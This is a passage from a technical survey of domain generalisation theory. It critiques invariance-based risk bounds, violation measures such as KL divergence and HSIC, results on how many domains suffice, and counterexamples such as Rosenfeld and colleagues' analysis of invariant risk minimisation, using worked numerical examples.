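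| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.373 | 0.441 | 1.119 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.053 | 0.325 | 2.083 |

The bound is correct and, for small margins, nearly exact. But it limits how far the *optimum* can fall on the reference distribution, and it does not limit the target risk of any particular network. At γ = 0.1 the optimum falls by 0.075 nats, within the permitted 0.08, while the risk in the 10% domain rises by 0.085. (Robey and colleagues count Colored MNIST among the datasets that break their assumptions, because its colours depend on the labels. These two domains by themselves satisfy the assumptions, since a colour swap turns one into the other.)

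A bound on a given network's target risk follows from the pairing argument used earlier. Pair each reference image with its transformed copy, which has the same label. If the predicted probability changes by γ on average and never goes below the confidence floor δ, then

$$R_e(f)\le R_0(f)+\frac{\gamma}{\delta}.$$

In the example with γ = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55, so the floor is 0.45 and the bound adds 0.22 nats, compared with a true difference of 0.16. With the usual floor of 0.05, the bound would add 2 nats, so a margin of 0.1 is far too large for a confident network.

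### Prices, penalties and unseen transformations

Robey and colleagues increase the penalty weight during training whenever the measured change in predictions exceeds γ, and decrease it otherwise. The final weight is the slope of $v$ at the chosen margin γ. For a convex problem, this slope is smaller than the slope at zero, so using it as an estimate of $L$ gives too low a value. In the colour example, the final weight is 0.707 for γ = 0.1. Multiplying it by the margin gives 0.071, which is less than the actual fall in $v$ of 0.075.

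Many other methods fix a penalty weight in advance. Robey and colleagues point out that learning theory then gives a guarantee for the sum of risk and penalty but not for each separately. The resulting violation can be hard to predict from the weight, so a paper that reports only the weight hasn't reported the violation. In the colour example, a weight of 0.8 forces the classifier to ignore colour, while a weight of 0.7 leaves a change in predictions of 0.11 and a weight of 0.5 leaves 0.37.

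The choice of $d$ matters even more. Robey and colleagues allow $d$ to be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how one probability distribution differs from another. For two nearby probabilities, it grows with the square of their difference. In the example, the change of 0.1 between 0.45 and 0.55 has a KL divergence of 0.020, and a change of 0.01 has one of 0.0002. Reducing the KL margin a hundredfold therefore reduces the change in the optimum only about tenfold, from 0.075 to 0.008 nats. Near zero, the optimum moves with the square root of the margin, so its slope is infinite and no finite constant can bound its change per unit of margin. The linear bound therefore fails for KL divergence, which the paper recommends as harmless.

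The full theorem compares the exact optimum $v(0)$ with the value of the training problem. It adds two terms to $L\gamma$, one for functions the network can only approximate and one that shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\ln N/N}$ with the number of examples $N$. But the training problem has constraints only for the training domains, whereas $v(0)$ has one for every domain, and the theorem as stated in the main text has no term for this difference. If training never includes a colour swap, the value of the training problem is 0.325 and the exact optimum is 0.693. This difference of 0.368 remains however small $\gamma$ is and however many examples there are. The theorem must therefore also assume that enforcing invariance on the training domains enforces it on the unseen ones.

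In practice they don't have the transformations either, so they train an image-to-image translation network on the source domains to generate altered copies. They acknowledge that this network cannot be expected to capture everything that varies in unseen domains. The margin they enforce therefore applies only to generated images.

### The excess-risk gap

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization*, measure the violation directly in units of loss. The *excess risk* of a classifier on a domain is its risk minus the lowest risk any classifier in a chosen set $\mathcal{C}$ reaches there, $R^*$. Their measure is the largest amount by which excess risk grows from source $S$ to target $T$:

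$$g=\max_{h\in\mathcal{C}}\Big[\big(R_T(h)-R_T^*\big)-\big(R_S(h)-R_S^*\big)\Big].$$

Rearranging the definition gives a bound for every $h$ in the set,

$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+\big(R_T^*-R_S^*\big)+g.$$

The bound is linear in $g$ with a constant of exactly 1, and needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a floor. However, computing $g$ requires labelled target data, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. In domain generalisation, one can therefore use the bound to evaluate a finished model but not to guarantee performance beforehand.

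The measure can be far smaller than a distance between distributions. In one of their examples, inputs lie on a line from −1 to 1, with one label left of zero and the other label right of zero. The source has 10% of its probability on the left and the target has 90%, so the total variation distance between them is 0.8. A classifier that puts the boundary at a small distance $r$ from zero has source and target error rates that differ by $0.8r$. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains the classifiers with boundaries within 0.0125 of zero, the gap is 0.01, because the classifiers that are good on the source are almost equally good on the target.

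Restricting $\mathcal{C}$ to good source classifiers can also hide a failure. Suppose the only candidates in Colored MNIST are the shape and colour classifiers, with the 90% domain as source and the 10% domain as target. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains only classifiers within five percentage points of the best source error, it contains colour alone. Colour then has zero excess error on both domains, so $g=0$, even though its target error is still 90%. The whole increase in error is in the term $R_T^*-R_S^*$. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by requiring $\mathcal{C}$ to contain the best target classifier. With shape included, $g$ is 0.65 and the bound for colour is 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.65 = 0.90, which equals its target error. For shape, however, the bound is 1.05, because $g$ describes the worst classifier in the set, which is colour.

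To estimate the gap for a network, they search near the trained head's parameters for another head whose risk differs as much as possible between domains. For a model trained on PACS with Mixup, which blends pairs of training examples, they found a nearby head with roughly the same source accuracy but target accuracy more than 30 points lower. Such a search can only show that the gap is at least a certain size, so finding no such head doesn't provide the upper limit the bound needs.

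### Targets inside and outside the mixtures

The source-only version of the method replaces the target with other sources. Suppose that for every head in $\mathcal{C}$, the highest and lowest source risks differ by at most $g$. Zhang and colleagues prove that each head's risks on any two mixtures of the sources then also differ by at most $g$, because the risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the source risks.

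Their training objective is the average source risk plus the largest difference between source risks that a perturbation of the head can produce. If the objective is at most $a$, and the perturbation changes a source's risk by at most $b$, they bound every source risk by $a+b$ and the risk on any mixture by $2a+b$. The second bound is weaker than necessary, because a mixture's risk can't exceed the highest source risk and so is also at most $a+b$. With $a=0.40$ and $b=0.05$, the guarantee for mixtures is 0.45 nats instead of a vacuous 0.85.

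None of this covers a target that is not a mixture. In Colored MNIST, the colour classifier's error rates in the two sources differ by only 0.10, yet its error in the 10% domain is 0.70 above the worse of them. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues treated this case in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*. They call the set of all mixtures the *convex hull* of the sources, find the mixture closest to the target, and prove

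$$R_T(h)\le\sum_i w_iR_i(h)+d_{\text{hull}}+d_{\text{src}}+m.$$

The weights $w_i$ are those of the closest mixture, and $d_{\text{hull}}$ is the divergence between that mixture's inputs and the target's. The largest divergence between any two sources is $d_{\text{src}}$, and $m$ is the average difference in label rules. Both divergences are of the same kind as in the classical inequality.

Albuquerque and colleagues cannot measure $d_{\text{hull}}$ from source data, so they train a network to make the sources indistinguishable, which reduces $d_{\text{src}}$. But if the sources share one label rule, the risk on the source mixture closest to the target is exactly $\sum_i w_iR_i(h)$, and moving from that mixture to the target adds at most $d_{\text{hull}}+m$. The theorem includes $d_{\text{src}}$ because its proof compares the target with each source separately. Even their corollary for targets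 inside the hull keeps the term, although the target risk there equals the weighted source risk. The theorem is therefore a poor reason for matching the sources. A better reason is that, on PACS, matching them also reduced the estimated divergence between the sources and the unseen domain in most cases.

Measuring only the inputs leaves the label rule to $m$, which is where Colored MNIST does its damage. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) extends the divergence analysis to joint distributions of inputs and labels. With total variation as the distance, this gives a simple bound. Let $t$ be the total variation between the target and the closest mixture. A confidence floor confines the loss to an interval of length $\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$, so

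$$R_T(h)\le\max_i R_i(h)+t\,\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

For error rates, the multiplier is 1. The mixture closest to the 10% domain is the 80% domain, at a distance of 0.70, so the bound for the colour classifier is 0.20 + 0.70 = 0.90, which is again exact. In nats with δ = 0.05, the multiplier is 2.94, so a classifier whose highest source risk is 0.30 keeps a guarantee below 0.693 only while the target is within about 0.13 of some mixture. A target outside the hull is therefore tolerable if the distance is small, but someone has to justify that distance without seeing the target.

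### A dependence score that is a squared distance

If the label rule is the same in every domain, the label is independent of the domain once the representation is known. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, by Behnam and Wang, measures departures from this condition and two others, one condition for each causal structure it considers. Its score is the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), which compares the joint distribution of two variables with the distribution they would have if they were independent. HSIC uses *kernels*, functions that measure how similar two values are. The paper's additive bound on test risk includes a term $C\cdot V$ for the invariance violation, where $V$ is the HSIC score for the true structure.

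The proof bounds the difference in risk between two domains under exact invariance. It contains no derivation of the claim that this difference grows by at most $C\cdot V$ under approximate invariance, and no formula for $C$. $C$ is described only as depending on the *faithfulness gap*, the smallest violation that a predictive representation incurs under a wrong causal structure.

A two-by-two example shows why the step is doubtful. Two domains are equally likely, and the representation is constant. Label 1 has probability $1/2+t$ in one domain and $1/2-t$ in the other, so the label-rule change is η = $2t$. The simplest kernel, which Behnam and Wang allow, is 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise, and with it

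$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\sum_{y,e}\big(P(y,e)-P(y)P(e)\big)^2.$$

Under independence, each of the four combinations of label and domain would have probability 1/4. The actual probabilities are $1/4+t/2$ or $1/4-t/2$, so each squared difference is $t^2/4$ and the four sum to $t^2$.

A classifier that always predicts label 1 has error rates $2t$ apart in these domains. To cover that difference, $C\cdot V$ requires $Ct^2\ge2t$, or $C\ge2/t$. This means a constant of at least 40 for a label-rule change of 0.1, at least 400 for 0.01 and at least 4,000 for 0.001. No fixed constant works for all small violations. Cross-entropy behaves the same way in general. If the label probabilities are $0.9\pm t$, HSIC is still $t^2$, and the best head for the pooled data outputs 0.9 and has risks that differ by $2t\ln 9$, or $4.39t$. (Around 1/2 the best pooled head outputs 1/2 and its risk doesn't change at all, which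 is a special case.)

The theorem as a whole may still hold, because its other terms, such as the highest source risk or the distance between environments, may cover the difference. The HSIC term would then be doing no work. A term that did the work in this example would have to use the square root, since η = $2\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}}$. The added risk would be at most

$$2\sqrt{V}\,\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta},$$

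and reducing the score a hundredfold would reduce the guarantee's loss only tenfold. With a representation that takes many values, even this is optimistic. HSIC averages over those values, so η can be large at a rare one, and opposite changes at different values can cancel unless the noise assumptions behind their conditional test hold.

Because of the square, their guarantee on the violation can also permit a large change in the label rule even when the bound is small. Leaving sampling error aside, the proof bounds $V$ by the highest source risk of an ideal invariant representation divided by the penalty weight, plus $\ln3/\beta$, where β sets how sharply the method chooses among the three structures. With a risk of 0.30, and a weight of 5 and β = 50, which are within the range they use, the bound is 0.082. In the two-domain example, this permits a label-rule change of 0.57.

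HSIC also depends on the kernel's scale. For the same two domains, with labels and domains coded as 0 and 1, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives an HSIC of $0.155\,t^2$, and one of width 10 gives about $0.000025\,t^2$. An HSIC value therefore can't be interpreted without its kernel, just as a displacement can't be interpreted without the head's Lipschitz constant.

### Checking the units

Whether a bound is linear in the violation depends on how the violation score scales with the underlying difference between the domains. When that difference is halved, total variation, label-rule change and absolute changes in prediction also halve, but KL divergence, HSIC and the squared gradient norm penalised by practical versions of invariant risk minimisation fall to about a quarter. A bound linear in any of these last three scores requires a separate argument, such as that the head is already optimal,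 so first-order changes in its loss cancel. The table converts a score of 0.01 into added risk for a head with a floor of 0.05.

| What the score of 0.01 measures | Largest matching change in a probability | Added risk (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Label-rule change | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Average absolute change in prediction | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| HSIC, two-domain example | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Average KL divergence between predictions | 0.07 | 1.41 |

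The KL row uses Pinsker's inequality, which says that two probabilities differ by at most the square root of half their KL divergence. This row has the largest added risk because a change in prediction is multiplied by $1/\delta=20$, while a change in the label rule is multiplied by only 2.94.

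## Estimating the violation from source domains

To use any of these bounds, the designers must replace ε or η with a number. They can use source data to estimate how far the sources are from satisfying an assumption among themselves, but to estimate how far the target is from the sources, they must also assume something about where the target comes from.

### Violations between the sources

The label-rule change is the easier of the two to estimate. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients with the same symptoms, of whom 300 are ill at one hospital and 330 at the other. The estimate of η is 0.03, but its 95% confidence interval reaches 0.07. With a floor of 0.05, the estimate adds 0.09 nats to the guarantee, while the upper end of the interval adds 0.21.

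Because η is a maximum, noise can also inflate its estimate. Suppose two hospitals with identical label rules each see 100 patients for each of 50 symptom patterns, and on average half the patients with each pattern are ill. The largest observed difference in illness rates between the hospitals would typically be about 0.17, although the true η is zero. A careful analysis would therefore report an upper confidence limit corrected for the number of patterns compared.

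Displacement is harder to estimate because it depends on the transplants as well as the data. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim measured it on their moral-questions dataset, which has three artificial panels. The Hausdorff term in their closure penalty measures how far transplanted points land from the other source's points. It fell from 998 to 662 to 377 as the penalty weight rose from 0 to 1 to 10. Over the same range, the error in the matrix equations rose from 1.06 to 1.19 per domain.

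If 377 is the sum over the six ordered pairs of panels, as their formula for the penalty implies, the average distance is about 63. Relaxed closure must cover the worst pair, so ε is at least that large. With the running example's floor of 0.05, the bound is vacuous unless $L_h$ is below about 0.002. At that value, the input to the head would have to move 450 units to take the head's prediction from 0.05 to 0.95. If 377 is instead the largest single distance, $L_h$ has to be below 0.0004.

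Finite-sample noise alone can't explain the Hausdorff term in this test, although Jalaldoust and Bareinboim describe all the residuals as consistent with such noise. More answers to the same questions would not remove the term, because these panels cannot satisfy exact closure, as shown earlier. A better search might still find matrices with a smaller residual, so the value of 377 depends on the search as well as the data.

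Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also checked whether the deduction map is the same in every panel. Wherever a panel had enough answers from one type of respondent, the fitted weights pointed in the same direction as the pooled weights, with a cosine similarity of 1.000. But cosine similarity ignores length, so it would stay at 1 if every weight doubled. That doubling can move the log-odds of an answer from 1 to 2 and its probability from 0.73 to 0.88, a label-rule change of 0.15. They call the whole exercise a self-consistency check because they built the dataset so that the assumptions would hold.

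### What source data cannot show

A small violation of invariance between sources doesn't limit the violation in the target. In Colored MNIST, holding out each source in turn would not reveal that the colour classifier fails in the test domain. The same is true of closure, since nobody can test it between a source and an unseen target.

Unlabelled target data collected after deployment may reveal patients unlike any in the sources, but detecting a change in the label rule requires labels. A hundred labelled target patients are enough to estimate a finished classifier's error rate with a standard error of at most five percentage points.

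The same hundred patients may help little with training. In their 2026 paper on rural clinics, Dwork and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a labelled target sample doesn't reduce the amount of source data needed until the sample is nearly large enough to learn from on its own.

### Sampling domains at random

The designers can say more about an unseen target if they assume that it and the sources are independent random draws from one population of domains. Suppose they fix a classifier and a limit on its violation, then test the classifier on $m$ new domains and find that it stays within the limit on all of them. If it exceeded the limit on more than 5% of the population, the chance of this result with $m = 59$ would be below $0.95^{59}$, or about 4.8%. The table gives the same calculation for other values of $m$.

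| Domains tested, all within the limit | Largest share of the population that may exceed it (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

PACS has four domains, so holding one out as the target leaves three sources. Even if all three satisfied an assumption to within ε, up to 63% of the population of domains might not.

This calculation is invalid if the designers choose the representation after seeing the domains, because they would choose one that looks invariant in those domains. Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2022), in *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*, proved a version that allows for this choice. They study linear systems in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. Each domain is produced by a random intervention that changes some of the weights or sets some variables to fixed values, but leaves the equation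 for the target variable unchanged.

Their representations select and weight the $n$ variables other than the target variable, and the loss is squared error. They call a representation Φ *ε-approximately invariant* if a single head $f$ satisfies

$$\lVert\nabla_f R_\theta(f\circ\Phi)\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

for every training intervention θ. The gradient is the slope of the risk as the head's weights change, and it is zero when the head is optimal. Here ε is therefore a slope, unlike the displacement ε elsewhere.

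According to their theorem, on the order of $n^4/\delta'$ training interventions are enough for approximate invariance to carry over to all but a fraction $\delta'$ of new systems, where $\delta'$ is unrelated to the confidence floor. The proof fixes the head and puts the weights in the representation, so each intervention passes or fails the gradient test on its own. The squared gradient is a degree-four polynomial in the $n$ weights, so each representation is a linear rule, in about $n^4$ dimensions, for sorting interventions into passes and failures.

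The *VC dimension* of a class of such rules is the largest number of items that the class can sort in every possible way. Here it is also about $n^4$, and by standard learning theory, a rule from the class that passes enough random interventions will pass most new ones. With six variables and δ′ = 0.1, $n^4/\delta'$ is about 13,000, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. If every intervention sets the values of the same $k$ variables, $k^4$ replaces $n^4$, and the figure falls to 810 for three variables.

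According to the theorem, all the representations that passed in training pass together in most new systems, but the proof shows only that each one separately passes in most new systems. Ten representations could each fail in a different tenth of the systems, so that every new system has one that fails. Designers who deploy a single representation need only the weaker result.

Parulekar and colleagues also show why a guarantee for every system would require far more interventions than a guarantee for most systems. In their example, $n$ variables form a chain that ends at the target variable. The first variable is always 1. Each later one copies its predecessor with probability 1/2 and is otherwise set to 0. The target variable is 1 only if every later variable copies its predecessor, which has probability $1/2^{n-1}$. With 21 variables, this happens in about one system in a million. In all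 the others the target variable is 0, so the first variable looks like an invariant predictor with no error, and a thousand training systems would almost certainly not reveal the exception. A guarantee for most systems can ignore this exception, but a guarantee for every system must rule it out, which takes on the order of $2^n$ interventions.

They tested persistence on a system of seven variables, with 3 to 20 training interventions, far fewer than the theorem requires. They checked every subset of the non-target variables and kept those whose least-squares weights varied little between training systems. Most of these subsets also had stable weights in a large percentage of 100 new systems. The percentage was lower when the new interventions came from a different distribution that flipped the signs of weights at random. The results are encouraging, but the experiment measured the stability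 of the fitted weights, not the gradient in the theorem.

The invariance that persists in these results does not imply low risk. A representation that discards every variable has a gradient of zero in every system, so it is perfectly invariant, but it predicts nothing. For a useful representation, the gradient limits only how much the risk exceeds that of the best head in the same system, not the best head's own risk. With squared error, this excess is at most $\varepsilon^2/(4\mu)$, where μ is the smallest variance of the representation in any direction. For ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.0025 when μ = 1 and 0.25 when μ = 0.01.

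### How many domains are enough

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) answers this question directly for error rates, without requiring invariance. It assumes that some classifier in the class has a reasonably low error rate in every domain, for instance below 25%. The learned classifier may then have a slightly higher error rate, such as 30%, but should stay within that limit on nearly all new domains.

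Their answer depends on the *domain shattering dimension*. For these numbers, it is the size of the largest set of domains with the following property: however one divides the set into two groups, some classifier has an error rate below 25% on every domain in the first group and above 30% on every domain in the second. If the dimension is $d$, the learner can pick the classifier whose highest source error is lowest. With $m$ random source domains, this classifier exceeds the tolerated rate on a fraction of new domains that is at most a constant times

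$$\frac{d\,(\ln m)^2}{m},$$

plus a small term for the confidence level. They prove a nearly matching lower bound, proportional to $d/m$, for a slightly larger family of domains and a somewhat stricter limit on the error.

These rates are slow. With $d=10$, 100 domains and a constant of 1, the upper bound is 2.1, which is vacuous because a fraction can't exceed 1. With 10,000 domains, the bound is 8.5%. But the dimension can be much smaller than the VC dimension of the classifiers, and it is 1 if all the domains are similar enough.

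ERM can fail in this setting no matter how many domains there are. Suppose one classifier has an error rate of 30% in every domain, and another has 0% in half the domains and 50% in the rest. ERM on the pooled data selects the second because its average error rate is only 25%, even though it exceeds the tolerated rate in half the domains.

The 2026 paper reduces the number of labelled *examples* needed. The total no longer grows with the number of sources if the learner has to compete only with classifiers that do well on 99% of the sources, instead of those that do well on all of them. The number of domains must still grow with the domain shattering dimension.

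Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, prove a hardness result for the average error over domains. For any learning algorithm, there is a population of domains on which the expected excess error is at least a constant times $\sqrt{(V-1)/E}$, where $V$ is the VC dimension and $E$ is the number of training domains, even with unlimited data from each. The bound comes from the hardest case, in which domains barely favour one label over the other. In that case, reducing the excess error tenfold takes a hundred times as many domains. Standard benchmarks have far too few, with three in Colored MNIST, four in PACS and six in DomainNet, although iWildCam, a set of camera-trap wildlife photographs, has 323.

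They drew the colour disagreement rate of each Colored MNIST training domain uniformly between 0 and 1, and tested on data where colour carries no information about the label. ERM's accuracy rose from 67.0% with 4 training domains to 73.1% with 20 and 74.4% with 192, close to the 75% achievable from shape alone. Invariant risk minimisation rose from 55.0% to 72.9% over the same range but was less accurate than ERM throughout.

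The experiment favours ERM more than a deployment might. As the number of domains grows, the pooled colour agreement approaches 50%, its value in the test domain, so pooling removes the influence of colour without any method for finding invariant features.

Wang and colleagues go too far when they also claim that their theorem predicts the failure of future algorithms on the original two-source Colored MNIST task. The theorem concerns the worst population for a learner that has no structural assumption to use, and a correct assumption can replace a great many domains. If the learner assumes closure under colour swaps, two sources are enough to identify the shape classifier. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim have since reported 76% accuracy on that task.

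### Guarantees for most domains

A designer may want a limit on risk that holds in, say, 90% of domains. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, train for this directly by minimising a chosen quantile of the classifier's risk over the population of domains. If the 90% quantile is 0.50 nats, the classifier's risk on a new domain from that population is at most 0.50 nats with probability 0.9. As the chosen quantile level approaches 1, the quantile approaches the worst-case risk.

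Since the true distribution of risks across domains is unknown, they estimate it from the source risks and smooth the estimate so that it extends beyond the highest observed risk. The choice of smoothing, not data from any domain, determines the shape of that extension. They prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the number of domains and examples grows, but acknowledge that the quantile level is precise only with many domains.

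A standard inequality for empirical distributions gives a rough idea of how many domains are needed. For a fixed classifier with known source risks and no smoothing, at 95% confidence, the true level behind a nominal 90% could be as low as 47% with 10 domains, but is at least 86% with 1,000. Eastwood and colleagues report good results with few domains, but the level then only sets how cautious the classifier is and can't be quoted as a probability.

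Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, start from the average risk over domains and add a margin for the spread. With probability at least $1-\kappa$, a new domain's risk is at most

$$\text{mean}+\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}}\times\text{standard deviation}.$$

If the mean is 0.30 nats and the standard deviation is 0.10, the limit is 0.50 nats for 80% of domains and 0.74 nats for 95%. The 0.74 limit is worse than the 0.69 nats expected from a coin toss between two classes.

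The mean and standard deviation also have to be estimated from the available domains. Li and colleagues' bound on the mean applies to losses between 0 and 1 and includes a sampling term that depends only on the number of domains. At 95% confidence, that term is 2.6 for three domains, so the bound is vacuous for any classifier. Reducing the term to 0.1 takes about 2,000 domains. Li and colleagues recommend choosing regularisation by holding out whole domains, which gives a fairer estimate of the average risk on new domains than holding out examples from known ones.

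All of these results assume that domains are drawn at random. Research hospitals that share their data are not a random sample of hospitals, and the sample leaves out places like a rural clinic without data. Source data alone cannot show whether such a clinic is a typical draw. Random sampling therefore replaces target-side closure with another untestable assumption, although designers can make this one more plausible by recruiting sources differently.

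### Working back from a tolerable risk

Designers who cannot estimate the violation can use *tipping-point analysis* instead. They choose the highest risk they would accept, solve the bound for the size of violation at which it reaches that risk, and ask whether knowledge of the field rules out a violation that large.

Suppose the exact guarantee in the running example is 0.30 nats and the highest tolerable risk is 0.50, so the violation may add at most 0.20. With $L_h=1$ and δ = 0.05, the floor-based bound allows a displacement of $0.20\times0.05=0.01$. With $L_z=4$, the logit-based bound allows $0.20/4=0.05$. If only the label rule changes, η may be as large as $0.20/2.94=0.068$. If there is both a displacement and a change in the label rule, their contributions must total at most 0.20.

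| Label-rule change η | Largest ε, floor-based bound | Largest ε, logit-based bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.021 |
| 0.068 | 0 | 0 |

To judge these numbers, someone has to express them in units an expert knows. Suppose the classifier uses one blood reading, divided by its standard deviation among patients, which is 20 units. A displacement of 0.01 is then 0.2 units, and 0.05 is one unit. If the manufacturer specifies that the analyser is never off by more than 0.6 units, ε is at most 0.03. The logit-based guarantee is then 0.42 nats, which is acceptable, while the floor-based guarantee is 0.90. Both bounds are valid for a linear logit, so the designers can use the logit-based one.

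They should then ask about the labels. With η = 0.02, a displacement of 0.03 is within the limit of 0.035. With η = 0.04, the limit is 0.021, and the guarantee rises to 0.54. The case for using the classifier therefore depends on whether the rate at which doctors diagnose patients with the same reading might differ by four percentage points at the new hospital. This can't be determined from the analyser's specification.

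A radiologist can't judge whether a distance of 0.05 among an image network's 2,048 coordinates is plausible. But with $L_z=4$, that distance changes the log-odds by at most 0.2, enough to move a prediction from 0.50 to 0.55. A radiologist can look at scans altered to cause such a change and say whether a new scanner might produce them. Comparing source machines makes this judgement easier. If scanning the same patients on two of them changes the log-odds by at most 0.15, the target's machine would have to differ by a third more to reach the limit of 0.2. This doesn't show that the target's machine stays within the limit.

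### The parallel with hidden confounding

Researchers who infer causes from observational data have the same difficulty with *hidden confounders*, unmeasured common causes of a supposed cause and its effect. They cannot tell from the data how strong such a confounder is, so they use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn their conclusion. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this reasoning to defend the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers. For a hidden factor to explain the whole association, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers had it, at least 90% of smokers would need to have it.

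That argument was persuasive because people could judge whether such a factor was likely. Cornfield's threshold is a minimum strength, so a weaker confounder cannot explain the association. Likewise, a violation below a classifier's tipping point is guaranteed to leave the risk tolerable. Above the tipping point, the designers lose only the guarantee. Because these bounds are loose, the classifier may still work well under a much larger violation.

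The panel example also has a hidden cause, and its threshold can be stated in units as plain as Cornfield's. On the earlier question, the share answering yes is 70 percentage points higher among consequentialists than among everyone else. A classifier that sees only the question therefore faces a label-rule change equal to 0.7 times the change in the consequentialists' share of the panel. A limit of 0.068 on η allows that share to change by just under ten percentage points, but the two panels described earlier differ by sixty. Someone who recruits panels can judge whether the next one might differ from the sources by more than ten points, and will probably think it could.

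## When a small measured violation permits a large loss

The linear bounds limit the added risk in terms of the violation in the target domain, which designers cannot measure. Training instead gives them a violation score on the source domains. Several papers describe classifiers with a tiny or zero score but a large loss in some target domain. These examples don't contradict the bounds, because each breaks an assumption the bounds need, though not all break the same one.

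### Invariant only near the training data

The best-known example comes from Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their model the label $y$ is 1 or −1, and two groups of features depend on it:

$$z_c\sim N(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2I),\qquad z_v\sim N(y\mu_s,\ \sigma_s^2I).$$

The mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ are the same in every domain, so the rule for predicting the label from $z_c$ is invariant. The $d$ *varying features* in $z_v$ have a mean $\mu_s$ and a variance that depend on the domain $s$. The classifier receives a function of all the features, which may be very complicated, but the classifier could in principle recover the features from it. Each source supplies infinite data.

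To build the bad predictor, Rosenfeld and colleagues draw balls of radius $\sigma_s\sqrt{2d}$ around $\mu_s$ and $-\mu_s$ for every source. The representation always keeps $z_c$, but it replaces the varying features with zeros inside the balls and keeps them outside. The head is the one ERM would choose for the full set of features. The resulting predictor equals the best invariant predictor inside the balls and the ERM predictor outside.

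A Gaussian point in $d$ dimensions usually lies about $\sigma_s\sqrt d$ from its mean, well inside its ball. The share of source points outside is at most $e^{-d/8}$, or about 4 in a million for $d=100$. The invariance penalty here is the squared slope of the source risk as the head's weights change. It scales with the square of that share (about $1.4\times10^{-11}$ for $d=100$), times a factor that grows only in proportion to $d$ and the squared size of the means.

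In a numerical example, 100 varying features each have variance 1, and one invariant feature has mean $y$ and variance 1. For label 1, each varying feature has mean 0.9 in one source and 1.1 in the other. The table gives error rates.

| Domain | Mean of each varying feature for label 1 | Best invariant predictor | ERM | Constructed predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 0.9 and 1.1 | 16% | 0% | 16% |
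| Target with correlations reversed | −1 | 16% | 100% | 16% |
| Target with correlations reversed and tripled | −3 | 16% | 100% | 100% |

The constructed predictor has a penalty below $10^{-8}$. It is also more accurate than the best invariant predictor on the few source points outside the balls, so its penalised training loss is lower at any penalty weight up to at least 150. The two predictors would differ on at most about four in a million source examples.

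The middle row shows that reversing the correlations isn't enough. The balls around $-\mu_s$ cover a plain reversal, so the theorem also requires the target's mean to be far from every $\mu_s$ and $-\mu_s$. Under that condition and two milder ones, the error rate exceeds 0.975 minus $q$, where $q$ bounds the share of target points that fall inside a ball. The published formula gives $q=3.7$ for the last row, which would make the theorem vacuous, but the proof overestimates the variance along a single direction by a factor of $d$. With the correct variance, $q$ is below one in a million. The corrected bound is therefore much stronger than the published one in high dimensions.

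Both hypotheses of the linear bounds fail here. The penalty averages over source points, and it hardly depends on what happens outside the balls, where nearly all the target points are. The relation between the varying features and the label is reversed there, so the label-rule change η is close to 1. If we instead treat the shift as a displacement, each point has to move about 40 units to keep its label. The log-odds also jump by hundreds at the edge of a ball, so the classifier has no finite Lipschitz constant in the features. Smoothing the jump wouldn't by itself make the guarantee useful, because even with a Lipschitz constant of 4, a displacement of 40 permits 160 nats.

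Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the penalty can't rule out a bad predictor, but their theorem does not address whether training would find one with such an odd shape. Their conclusion that invariant risk minimisation fundamentally does not improve on ERM in this setting is therefore stronger than what they prove. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* objects that the example relies on domains that barely overlap. The target does barely overlap with the sources, but the sources may overlap with each other. The two sources in the table have a total variation distance of only 0.68.

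### Fewer domains than varying features

Restricting the classifier to linear functions of the features rules out the trick with the balls, but not a simpler failure. Suppose two varying features have variance 1, and their means for label 1 are (2, 1) in one source and (1, 2) in the other. Their sum has mean 3 in both, so a classifier that uses only the sum has the same label rule in both sources, a penalty of exactly zero and an error rate of 1.7%. In a target with means (−2, −1), its error rate is 98.3%.

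A third source with means (2, 2) would expose the false invariance, because no weighted sum of the two features has the same mean in all three sources. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that if there are more sources than varying features, and the sources aren't arranged in some special way, every linear representation that passes the invariance test ignores the varying features. They also prove that if there are no more sources than varying features, some representation uses the varying features, passes the test and has a lower source risk than the best invariant predictor. A method that minimises source risk subject to exact invariance will then choose a representation that uses the varying features.

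They checked this with three invariant and six varying features. The invariant features gave 71.9% accuracy and the varying ones 99.8% on the training distribution. With up to six sources, invariant risk minimisation behaved much like ERM and failed when they reversed the correlations, although it occasionally found the invariant solution at exactly six. With more than six, it did far better than ERM, but training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they carefully tuned the penalty weight and learning rate.

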